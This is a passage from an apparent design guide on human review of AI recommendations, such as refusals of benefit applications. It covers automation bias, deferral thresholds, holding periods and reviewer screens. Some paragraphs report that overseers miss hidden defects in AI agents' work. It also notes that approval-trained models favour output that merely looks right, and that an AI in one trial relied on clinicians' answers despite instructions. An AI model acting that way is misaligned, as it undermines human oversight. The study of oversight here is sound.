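People usually did better with AI than without it, but worse than either the person or the AI, whichever was better, would have done alone. Two analyses of almost entirely different studies found this pattern. Results varied widely between studies, so the averages can't predict how any particular office will do. The older analysis is more relevant to the portal because the newer one excluded simple predictive models like those that score benefit applications.

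The 2024 analysis found that the outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. When sorting images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

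These experiments aren't enough reason for an agency to drop human review once its model outperforms its staff, because they measure only performance on a set task. They don't measure whether a person noticed that an applicant's savings were for a funeral, or whether anyone could be held to account for the refusal. But they do cast serious doubt on the assumption that a second look can only help when the goal is to catch errors.

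### When the machine gives reasons

Most of the older experiments used models that produced a score or a label. A language model can also write a fluent explanation, which might help a reviewer find an error in the recommendation or convince her that a wrong recommendation is right.

In one experiment, showing people reasons along with a model's answers helped them judge those answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave participants questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with answers from a model that was right 60% of the time. When the model was wrong, participants who saw only its answer chose the correct one 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for those who also saw reasons written by a language model. The reasons didn't merely make participants suspicious, because those who saw them also agreed with correct answers more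 often (89.2% compared with 62.5%). They got 72.5% of the questions right and were the only group to outperform the model.

An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, but a portal reviewer won't notice that a convincing explanation is based on a misread bank statement unless she opens the statement. People often don't check the source. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which explanations and links to sources reduced overreliance, although few participants inspected the evidence behind the links.

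People have similar difficulty overseeing AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. Participants who missed a hidden defect were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found that people missed small but important errors in a long record of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them faster and more confident but no more accurate.

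People and AI agents may notice different problems. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three experiments. The person detected only 12% of the errors made by one group of agents in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. But the agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the person was useful for asking whether a result made physical sense. The agents also corrected the person, for instance when the person mistakenly said that no data had been collected yet.

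*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives reasons to expect checking to get harder. Developers train language models partly on human approval, which favours output that looks right to a human judge. The models' mistakes may also differ from people's, so reviewers' experience of human errors could be a poor guide to where to look. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the programmers' misplaced confidence is consistent with it.

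### Why rare errors are hard to catch

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but each remaining mistake is harder to find. Each of the portal's two reviewers handles 30 recommended refusals a day. One in five is wrong, so she sees about six errors a day. If only one in 100 were wrong, she would see one about every three days. After dozens of correct recommendations in a row, opening another bank statement would seem less worthwhile, and she would get less practice at recognising errors. The errors that are easy to spot are also likely to disappear first, because the supplier can find and fix them too.

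A careful reviewer's doubts also become less reliable as the model improves, because a growing share of the recommendations she questions will be correct. If she learns that she is usually wrong when she disagrees, she may reasonably stop disagreeing, and then she will miss the rare case in which she would have been right.

Suppose the portal's two reviewers matched the rates in the LSAT experiment, agreeing with 89.2% of correct refusals and catching 47.5% of wrong ones. Each week they would approve about 29 of the 60 wrongly refused applicants, but also about 26 people who don't qualify, so wrong decisions would fall only from 60 to 57. If a better model wrongly refused just 15 people out of 300, the same reviewers would correct seven of those refusals and wrongly approve 31 people, raising the number of wrong decisions from 15 to 39.

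With the better model, that review is worth having only if the agency considers a wrong refusal more than four times as harmful as a wrong approval, which is defensible if the refusal means someone loses her home. A real reviewer would probably adjust to the better model and overturn less often. But she would then catch fewer of the wrong refusals, and the rarer those are, the less likely anyone is to notice that she is missing them.

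This reasoning is stronger than the direct evidence for it. The model in the LSAT experiment was wrong 40% of the time, and frequent errors probably make reviewers look more alert than they would be with an accurate model. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that people can't reliably catch by reviewing outputs alone.

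### Where review worked

The studies differ in what people could see, what they knew and what kind of error they were looking for.

| Who decided | What they had besides the recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline screeners in Allegheny County | The call itself, the original records and experience from before the tool | Corrected many scores that were too low and fewer that were too high |
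| Swedish caseworkers | A conversation with the jobseeker | Four in five did worse than the algorithm |
| Professionals in Italy and Germany | The same facts about applicants that the generic AI used | Mostly went their own way, but passed on some of its bias |
| Online participants in the United States | CVs of equal quality | Passed on nearly all of the bias |

Having information that the machine lacks seems to matter most when people check its recommendations. Allegheny's screeners could hear the caller and open the administrative records, so they could see the correct family history even when the tool had counted it as zero. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their AI to facts that the professionals also saw, which made the comparison fair but left the professionals with no additional facts for correcting the AI.

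In the Swedish study, caseworkers spoke to each jobseeker and still did worse, which shows that extra information isn't enough. The kind of error may explain the difference. Someone can check whether a zero was entered wrongly, but a caseworker who disagrees about a person's job prospects is making a rival prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that people are less reliable at judging who will succeed or come to harm than at spotting a mislabelled picture. The portal's reviewers mostly need to establish whether an applicant qualifies now, which should suit them better than prediction, provided they can open the documents.

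The effect of experience is harder to separate from other factors. Allegheny's screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. If they wouldn't, an office could gradually lose its ability to catch errors as experienced staff leave, even if the software and the review process stayed the same.

Checking a recommendation takes time and effort. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research linking time pressure and complex tasks to overreliance, and they give having time to inspect the original data as one likely reason the screeners succeeded. In the American hiring experiment, the researchers gave participants about a minute for each qualified candidate to match real recruitment. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes research in which people were especially likely to skip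 their own checks when they had a lot to keep in mind.

Feedback is the least tested of these conditions. The professionals in Italy and Germany complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. Sweden's service has no personal caseworkers and assigns each follow-up meeting separately, so a caseworker who rejects a recommendation will seldom meet the same jobseeker again and could repeat a mistake for years. This lack of feedback is a plausible reason for the poor results there, but Rambjer did not test it.

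Allegheny's screeners could also act on their doubts by overriding even the highest scores with a supervisor's approval, and they often did.

### Can online participants stand in for caseworkers?

Researchers often recruit paid online participants because a large experiment with caseworkers is slow and expensive. The participants in the American hiring experiment earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and nobody lost a job because of their choices. A screener who ignores a report of abuse, however, may have to explain her decision if a child is later hurt. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, earlier research found that this kind of accountability reduces automation bias.

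Evidence is mixed on whether the type of participant matters. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people from online work platforms gained less from AI than others did, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such differences may reflect other features of the experiments. In the hiring experiment, participants' hiring experience made no detectable difference to how far they followed the AI, though many had only a little experience.

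*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people who make forecasts for a living relied on an algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Experiments with online participants may therefore overestimate how readily caseworkers will follow a machine's recommendations and underestimate how often they will wrongly overrule them.

Professionals doing an artificial task aren't a perfect substitute either. A banker who guesses how much a stranger will repay in an online game can't use most of what she knows about lending. The Allegheny and Swedish studies are better guides for the portal than either hiring experiment because they followed staff doing their own jobs. But their results differ on whether staff improve on the algorithm, so an agency can't assume that its reviewers will resemble the screeners rather than the caseworkers.

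## Choosing where in the process the person decides

How well reviewers protect applicants depends partly on which cases reach them and whether a decision has to wait for their review. A builder can choose from five basic arrangements or combine them.

| Arrangement | Person's involvement | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every case, with the model as adviser | Constitutive | Everyone gets a person | Reviewers run short of time |
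| The machine may approve, but only a person may refuse | Constitutive for refusals | Reviewers spend their time on the people a decision could hurt most | Nobody sees the wrong approvals |
| The model defers uncertain cases | Constitutive for deferred cases | Reviewers spend their time where errors seem most likely | Confident errors go through |
| The machine acts, and a person can reverse it within a holding period | Corrective | Nothing waits for a busy reviewer | A decision stands if nobody looks at it |
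| Two people must agree | Constitutive for both | One can catch the other's mistake | It costs twice as much, and both may miss the same error |

### Constitutive and corrective involvement

The terms in the second column come from Baum and Laux and define the gate and the switch more exactly. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process can't produce an effective decision without her, and corrective if the process produces one by default but she can prevent or change it. A required sign-off is constitutive even if it is routine. If someone watches a decision closely and chooses not to step in, she makes no causal difference to it.

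A builder has to apply the test to each kind of decision separately. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but reroutes around traffic by itself unless the driver overrides it. The driver's involvement is constitutive for lane changes and corrective for routes. Similarly, an agency that says it has "a human in the loop" may have one for only some outcomes.

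An application guarantees that a person makes the final decision only if her involvement is constitutive, meaning that no decision can be made without her. If her role is corrective, she decides the cases in which she intervenes, and the machine decides the rest. Even constitutive involvement is not enough if she approves the machine's output without really reviewing it.

### A person decides every case

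When a person decides every case, nobody goes without human review, and the reviewer can notice facts that the form had no field for. The usual objection is that there are too many cases. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, observes that the approach does not scale because every decision needs a person.

Having a person make every final decision can reduce accuracy. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an experiment in which online participants judged whether statements from a fact-checking database were true. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. When participants decided every statement, they were right 72.3% of the time, slightly less than the AI alone (73.3%). When the AI decided the statements it was confident about and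 people decided only the rest, accuracy rose to 74.9%. Participants trusted their own information too much, so they overruled the AI too often when it was confident.

The participants were not professional fact-checkers, and the experiment measured only accuracy. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that sending more cases to people is the cautious choice.

### Only a person may refuse

If the example portal approves applications automatically but only a reviewer can refuse one, reviewers handle 300 cases a week instead of 1,000. At 12 minutes each, that takes 60 hours instead of 200. The other 700 applicants get an immediate answer. However, no reviewer sees the 35 wrong approvals.

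The agency also stops learning about its approvals, because its reviewers record corrections only to recommended refusals. If applicants discover a kind of forged bank statement that the software accepts, no reviewer will see it. A random sample of 50 approvals a week would take ten hours to review and would include two or three wrong ones on average. Correcting those would fix only a small share of the errors, but over several weeks the samples could reveal a sharp rise in wrong approvals.

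The arrangement suits decisions where one outcome hurts the affected person far more than the other. It would be a poor choice for a website that vets people to work with children, because a wrong approval endangers children rather than the applicant.

The agency also has to define "refuse" broadly. The database may record a grant for half the amount requested as an approval, although the applicant was refused the other half. If the portal closes an application because a document is missing, the database may not record a decision. The rule should cover every outcome that leaves an applicant with less than she asked for.

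### Deferral and Chow's rule

Deferral sends cases to a person according to how likely the model is to be wrong. The simplest version uses a confidence threshold. Most models produce a probability along with their answer, and the software sends a person any case in which that probability is too close to 0.5.

In research on character recognition that began in 1957, C. K. Chow worked out where to put the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out his rule for questions with two possible answers. If handing a case to a person costs 20% as much as an error, the software answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and hands over everything in between.

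Chow's rule fits a situation in which whoever receives the case always gets it right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out. Reviewers don't, so the rule needs another term. Let p be the chance that the model is wrong about a case, h the chance that the reviewer would be wrong, C the cost of an error and r the cost of a review. Leaving the case to the model costs pC on average. Sending it to a person costs r for the review plus hC for her own mistakes. The case should therefore go to a person if

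pC > r + hC, which is the same as p > h + r/C.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of this comparison, in which a case goes to the expert if the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the penalty for asking.

Suppose a review on the portal costs £8, which is 12 minutes at £40 an hour, and reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases. If an error costs £500, r/C is 0.016 and the threshold is p = 0.116. If an error costs £2,000, the threshold is 0.104. Under Chow's original rule, with a perfect reviewer, the two thresholds would be 0.016 and 0.004.

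Making an error four times as harmful therefore barely changes which cases reach a person. The threshold for sending a case to review never falls below 0.10, the reviewer's error rate, however serious the harm. Sending her cases that she is more likely than the model to get wrong adds errors that are just as serious. An agency that wants people to decide more of its serious cases needs to make its reviewers more accurate.

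The portal's recommended refusals are wrong 20% of the time on average, which is above the threshold, and its recommended approvals are wrong 5% of the time, which is below it. Reviewers who are wrong in one case in ten would reduce the errors among the 300 refusals from 60 to 30 but increase those among the 700 approvals from 35 to 70. The formula therefore supports allowing only a person to issue refusals, at least when the agency applies it to whole groups.

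### When errors have different costs

The lesson about the threshold depends on assigning the same cost to every mistake. Reviewers who matched the rates in the law school test experiment would leave 57 wrong decisions among the 300 recommended refusals, an error rate of 19%. If every error cost £2,000, the threshold would be 19.4%, and the refusals, with an error rate of 20% before review, would only just be worth reviewing.

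But only 31 of those 57 errors are wrong refusals. The other 26 are approvals of people who don't qualify. If a wrong refusal costs £2,000 and a wrong approval £500, the errors and reviews together cost about £77,000 a week, compared with £120,000 if nobody reviews the refusals. If the reviewers' error rates were the same for every case, review would be worthwhile when a refusal had more than about a 6% chance of being wrong.

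A deployer should measure how often reviewers miss a wrong refusal separately from how often they overturn a correct one, because combining them into one error rate can make useful reviewers look almost worthless.

Agencies that do not want to put a number on the harm of a wrong refusal can instead cap the share of errors among decisions that go out without review. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) takes this approach, using experts' evaluations of AI answers to choose which to release and which to escalate. In the portal, 5% of automatic approvals are wrong. To meet a 3% cap, the agency would also have to send the most doubtful approvals to a reviewer.

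### Learning to defer

Reviewers are better at some cases than others, which a single figure for h does not show. Learning-to-defer methods train software to predict when the person will do better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier, which answers the question, and a rejector, which first chooses whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The training data include the correct answer and the expert's answer for each past case, so the software can learn the expert's strengths as well as the model's.

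For example, the portal's reviewers might be wrong about irregular wages 4% of the time and about foreign bank statements 25% of the time. If each error cost £500, the thresholds would be 0.056 and 0.266. If the model had a 15% chance of error on either kind of case, a person would decide the case with irregular wages, and the model would decide the one with a foreign bank statement.

An agency that bought its model usually can't retrain it. Soen and colleagues therefore study "post-hoc" methods, which leave the model as it is and train only the deferral rule.

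The data are harder to get than the software. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that experts' answers are on record and that conditions stay the same after training. The risks it lists include unequal error rates between groups and unclear accountability. On the portal, the agency would need to independently establish the correct outcome of many old cases, because a reviewer's decision doesn't prove she was right.

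### Confident errors

Every version of deferral needs a good estimate of p. If the software adds a zero to someone's savings, the model will recommend refusal with high confidence, and the case will never reach a person. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off, and proposed separate thresholds for different answers.

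The problem also affects language models. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested deferral on questions that ranged from reading long documents to detecting deception. GPT-5-mini, a small model, was right 68.9% of the time by itself. Sending questions to people based on the AI's confidence raised this to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The gain was small partly because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and partly because the AI's confidence was similar whether its answer was right or wrong. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The people were not experts, and experts might have improved the results more.

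Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, in which people find faulty output themselves. Deferral provides only handover, so an agency that relies on it still needs someone to look for errors among the cases that the model handled with confidence.

Better models also leave less for people to do. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would reduce the share of statements that should go to people in their fact-checking task from 45.5% to 13.9%. The gain over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4.

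### Tired reviewers and long queues

Most methods for deciding which cases to send to an expert assume that the expert's error rate is fixed, but it can change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues use the expert's recent record to send her fewer cases as she tires. This improved results in their experiments, but most of the experts were simulated, and in the X-ray test the researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

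If a reviewer's error rate on the portal rose from 10% to 20% during the afternoon, the threshold would rise from 0.116 to 0.216, and the software would start automatically refusing people it would have sent to her that morning. Giving her a break would be better. Mou and colleagues warn that their method can reduce human oversight in this way, and that employers could use the records to monitor staff.

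A long queue has a similar effect. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the cost of deferral as varying with the queue, because experts can handle only a limited number of cases. If delays in a hard winter raised the cost of each review on the portal from £8 to £40, the threshold would rise to 0.18, and fewer applicants would reach a person at a time when more of them needed help.

The deferral rule can also change how accurate the reviewer is. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that deferral can give people a skewed mix of cases. With chest X-rays, three methods handed over about 10% of all images but 38% to 48% of those from the rarer class. The researchers then asked 226 people to sort galaxy images into two types. Those who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than those who saw a balanced mix. The researchers suspect that people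 expect some variety and doubt themselves when the same answer keeps coming up. Four in five of the portal's recommended refusals are correct, so a reviewer who has just confirmed a dozen might wrongly approve the next applicant because another refusal feels unlikely. Telling reviewers roughly what mix to expect might help.

### Being heard

The formula counts only errors. Refusing the applicant who is saving for a funeral is correct under the written limit, so p is low. Raising C makes no difference, because C measures how bad an error is and refusing her isn't an error. The formula also gives no value to having a person listen to her before the agency refuses.

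Deferral alone would also leave some refusals entirely to the model. Suppose the model has an 8% chance of error on each of 100 of the 300 recommended refusals. Leaving these to the model would produce eight errors, while human review would produce ten and cost £800, so the formula assigns them to the model. All 100 applicants would then receive a solely automated refusal, which the agency may not be allowed to issue in the EU.

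An agency that wants a person to consider every refusal therefore needs a fixed rule requiring this, regardless of the formula's result. It can still use the model's uncertainty to choose which refusals get a longer review or a second reviewer.

### Holding periods

A holding period gives a person a fixed time to stop or reverse the machine's decision. The important design choice is what happens when the time runs out. A reviewer's involvement is constitutive if the portal keeps each refusal until she releases it, and corrective if the portal sends the refusal after two days unless she objects. Baum and Laux focus on whether she can intervene before the decision takes effect, so a longer hold doesn't turn her power to veto a refusal into a requirement that she approve it.

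The two designs fail differently when reviewers can't keep up. In the hard winter, the model recommends 600 refusals a week and the reviewers have time to read 300 properly. If a reviewer must release each refusal, another 300 applicants are left waiting each week, and everyone can see the queue growing. If refusals go out automatically after two days, 300 a week are sent unread. About 60 of those are wrong if the errors are evenly spread, yet the agency still appears to be meeting its deadline.

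If a reviewer reads a refusal and accepts it by doing nothing, the log looks the same as if she had never opened it, unless the portal records which cases she considered. The agency should treat unopened refusals as solely automated decisions.

Some services let the machine act at once and allow a person to undo the action later. This makes sense when waiting is dangerous and reversal is easy. For example, a web shop might lock an account overnight because someone seems to have stolen the password, and a member of staff can unlock it in the morning. But if a delivery app suspends a courier for two days pending review, he has already lost two days' pay by the time a person reviews the case. The EU's Platform Work Directive prohibits this design by requiring a human to make the decision to suspend.

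Holding periods are more useful for the portal's approvals. A delay of a few hours would give an investigator time to stop a payment based on a forged statement, and if nobody reviewed the case, the applicant would still get her money the same day.

### Two people must agree

A two-person rule can protect the applicant or the machine's recommendation, depending on which decision needs both people. Suppose two reviewers each catch half of the portal's 60 wrong refusals, independently of each other. If a refusal needs both signatures, either reviewer can stop it, and they correct 45. They correct only 15 if both must sign to overturn a recommendation. Allegheny County used the second kind of rule for its highest risk scores, requiring call screeners to get a supervisor's approval not to investigate. That may be sensible when following the recommendation protects a child, but it would be wrong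 for the portal.

The figure of 45 is optimistic. Two reviewers who rely on the same summary of a misread bank statement will probably both miss the error, and each may read less carefully because she expects the other to catch mistakes. The second reviewer should therefore open the documents herself and decide before she learns what the first one thought. Requiring two signatures also makes it easier to stop a correct refusal, so the agency will pay more grants to people who don't qualify.

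The European Data Protection Supervisor asks for two independent checks, which would double the cost of each review to £16. The agency could reserve them for its most serious cases, for example those where the applicant faces eviction or has no other income. If the two reviewers disagree, the agency should pay the grant.

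## Designing the screen on which the person decides

An agency can send the right cases to a trained reviewer and give her enough time, yet still lose much of the benefit if the web page where she decides is badly designed. Suppose the example portal's supplier delivers an ordinary dashboard that lists cases by score and marks each one red, amber or green. When the reviewer opens a case, she sees the recommendation and a short summary, with "refuse" already selected and a button to confirm it. The applicant's documents are behind a link. Each of these features saves time, but together they make it much easier to agree with the recommendation than to check it.

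### The queue and its colours

Sorting a queue by score shows the reviewer which cases deserve attention before she has read any of them. It also groups the clearest refusals together, and an experiment by Pesenti and colleagues suggests that long runs of similar cases may make her less accurate.

Showing a score in one of two colours reduces a continuous scale to a yes-or-no judgement. If the portal's cut-off were 0.40, the model would rate applicants with scores of 0.39 and 0.41 almost the same, but one would appear in red and the other in green. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, measured how such a marker affects experts. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI tool showed its confidence in each finding, with a red triangle beside those at 60% or more.

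Radiologists who saw the tool's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the tool's threshold for showing a triangle and 48% of those just above it, a rise of 28 percentage points. A second group, which recorded its own view before seeing the output, reported 25% and 40%. This group hardly ever changed its answers afterwards, so its 15-point rise probably reflects differences in the X-rays themselves. The triangle would then account for the other 13 points of the first group's rise. It had little effect on findings that needed immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more closely.

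The hiring managers who barely looked at "red" candidates were responding to a similar cue. The portal's queue should therefore show no score or colour. It can sort cases by a fact about the applicant, such as the date her rent is due, and then by how long she has waited.

In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, all four groups designed ways to sort or group the cases, and one participant wanted to start with those where the AI was least confident, "where they need me most". That order would make the work feel more useful, but it would put the model's confident errors last in the queue.

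### Preselected outcomes and bulk actions

If the page opens with "refuse" selected, a reviewer can agree with one click but needs at least two to disagree. The log also doesn't show whether the reviewer chose refusal or left the setting alone. In the X-ray experiment, every answer started at "no", which was usually right because only about 7% of the possible findings were present. Fogliato and colleagues did not test whether this default made the radiologists miss findings. The argument against preselecting refusal therefore rests more on reasoning than on measurement, but leaving the choice blank has almost no downside for the agency. The buttons for approving, refusing and asking for more information should be the same size and need the same number of clicks.

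Two of the workshop groups left out the accept button. Their overseer would change the grades she disagreed with and then finish the session, so that she would not regrade every test. This makes sense if her job is to watch over an automatic process. On the portal, where every refusal needs a person's decision, this design would count doing nothing as agreement.

A button that confirms 50 refusals at once can be ruled out without an experiment, because nobody can consider 50 people with one click. Bulk actions are useful for holding refusals back, because a reviewer who notices the same fault in many cases can remove them all from the queue at once.

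### The case file

When the summary is on the page and the bank statement is behind a link, a busy reviewer will read the summary. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people accept an answer without checking when checking takes too much effort, and they rely less on wrong answers when checking becomes easier. On this view, the agency should focus its design effort on making the documents quick to inspect instead of reminding reviewers to be careful.

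The page can instead open the form and the documents side by side, with no summary above them. The Allegheny screeners, who corrected many scores that were too low, could see the original records this way. Once the reviewer has read the statement, the page can outline the figures that the software took from it. If the software has added a zero to the applicant's savings, the outlined figure will not match the one in the file.

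Layout also affects what people think their job is. One workshop participant knew that the task was to oversee an AI, but slipped back into grading the answers because they looked like an ordinary exam. This effect was unhelpful in the workshop but would be useful on the portal, because a page that looks like an application, rather than a list of model outputs, encourages the reviewer to assess the applicant instead of the model.

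### Cognitive forcing

Holding back the recommendation until the reviewer has formed a view is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they see or accept the machine's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to decisions made with AI. They suspected that people seldom think through each recommendation and instead form a general impression of whether the machine is any good.

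Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they had to click to see it.

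When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion from the start named the right ingredient in 8% of their answers, compared with 27% for people using the forcing designs. People without any AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong suggestions. Over all questions, showing the suggestion immediately and forcing led to almost the same accuracy (56% and 57%), which suggests that participants who resisted more bad suggestions also turned down some good ones. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering before seeing the suggestion is better than waiting for it.

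### The trial with 48 physicians

A newer trial in people with medical training found no benefit from answering before seeing the AI's answer. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's.

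The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. They then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that and 0% on the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

As the AI became less accurate, the physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, physicians who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Half of the recordings were normal and half abnormal, so 52% is about what guessing would achieve. The initial answers of those who answered first had not become significantly less accurate over the experiment, so these physicians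 must have abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

The evidence that forcing didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Each group had 24 people, and individual scores varied widely. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the main paper reports no separate test for the last block. An AI that is always wrong is also an extreme case.

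### Why forming a view first helps some people

Trainee teachers were misled less often by an AI's mistakes when they answered before seeing its recommendation. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) gave students at a Chinese university 12 classroom scenarios and asked them to choose both a teaching plan and the reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a plausible mistake. In those cases, students who answered first chose the right plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for students who saw the recommendation first. They copied the whole mistake 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other group. When the recommendation was good, the two groups did about equally well (65.2% and 66.2%).

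The veterinary radiologists fell in between. On the findings with the most reliable answers, those who recorded a view first were slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). They changed only about 5% of the answers that the AI disagreed with. Keeping their answers protected them from some of the AI's errors, but the AI was more accurate than they were, so they also missed chances to improve.

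Recording a first view seems to protect people only if they are willing to defend it. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and kept their answers. The physicians, nearly half of whom had no professional experience, lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the 96% figure made them doubt what they heard. The students were also beginners, but they had committed to a reason and could reread the scenario. This may explain why a "normal" or "abnormal" answer given without a reason was so easy to give up, although comparing separate experiments can't prove it.

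Like the students, the portal's reviewers can point to a specific fact, such as a line in a bank statement, so the page should ask for that fact along with their first view. The agency should also be careful about how it describes the model. Saying that it is right in 90.5% of cases would be true, but would give reviewers too much confidence in its recommended refusals, one in five of which is wrong.

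If a language model writes the reasons shown to the reviewer, the application should hide the reviewer's initial opinion from the model. Otherwise the model may repeat that opinion, and the reviewer would mistake the repetition for confirmation. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) describes a trial in which an AI gave clinicians a second opinion. The AI was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it had relied on that answer anyway.

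### How the page words the result

The portal could show a recommendation, such as "refuse", or only what the software found. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) tested a similar difference with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their choices showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged something about the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

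Descriptive wording only partly solves the problem. The red triangle in the X-ray experiment recommended no action but still swayed the radiologists. However, it showed them an answer to the question they were working on, whether the finding was there. A flag on the portal is safer if it gives a fact and leaves the conclusion to the reviewer. For example, it could read "The software counted a payment on 4 March as wages", which shows her what to check, instead of "income too high", which gives her the conclusion.

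Most of the workshop groups asked for confidence scores, but showing one may achieve little. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure did no better than people who saw only the explanation. Faas and colleagues suggest showing an average for each type of exercise instead of a figure for each test. The portal could likewise show reviewers how often recommended refusals based on irregular wages have turned out to be wrong. That figure comes from checked cases rather than the model's own confidence, so reviewers can learn from it about errors the model makes with high confidence.

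### Reasons that help and reasons that persuade

Explanations have both reduced and increased reliance on wrong answers. Buçinca and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people took an explanation, whatever its content, as a sign of competence and trusted the AI more. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate a language model's accuracy. In the law school test experiment, however, written reasons helped people reject wrong answers.

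The argument in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* accounts for much of this. It attributes the earlier failures to tasks in which checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the problem, so people gained little by reading it. A reviewer on the portal could not test the explanation "the applicant's financial profile does not indicate hardship", but would need only seconds to check a reason linked to one line of the statement.

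Some researchers have tried giving only part of the explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar, and partial explanations reduced their reliance on incorrect suggestions. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of defences against manipulative chatbots, reports that full explanations reduced it more. A careful person can check the answers to those tasks on the spot, so they give the agency little reason to hide part of the model's reasoning from a reviewer who may have to explain the refusal.

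The screen can also show reasons without a recommendation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports earlier work in which this was more useful to people who enjoy demanding thinking. An agency can't count on every reviewer to enjoy it, especially late in the workday.

### What the reviewer has to write

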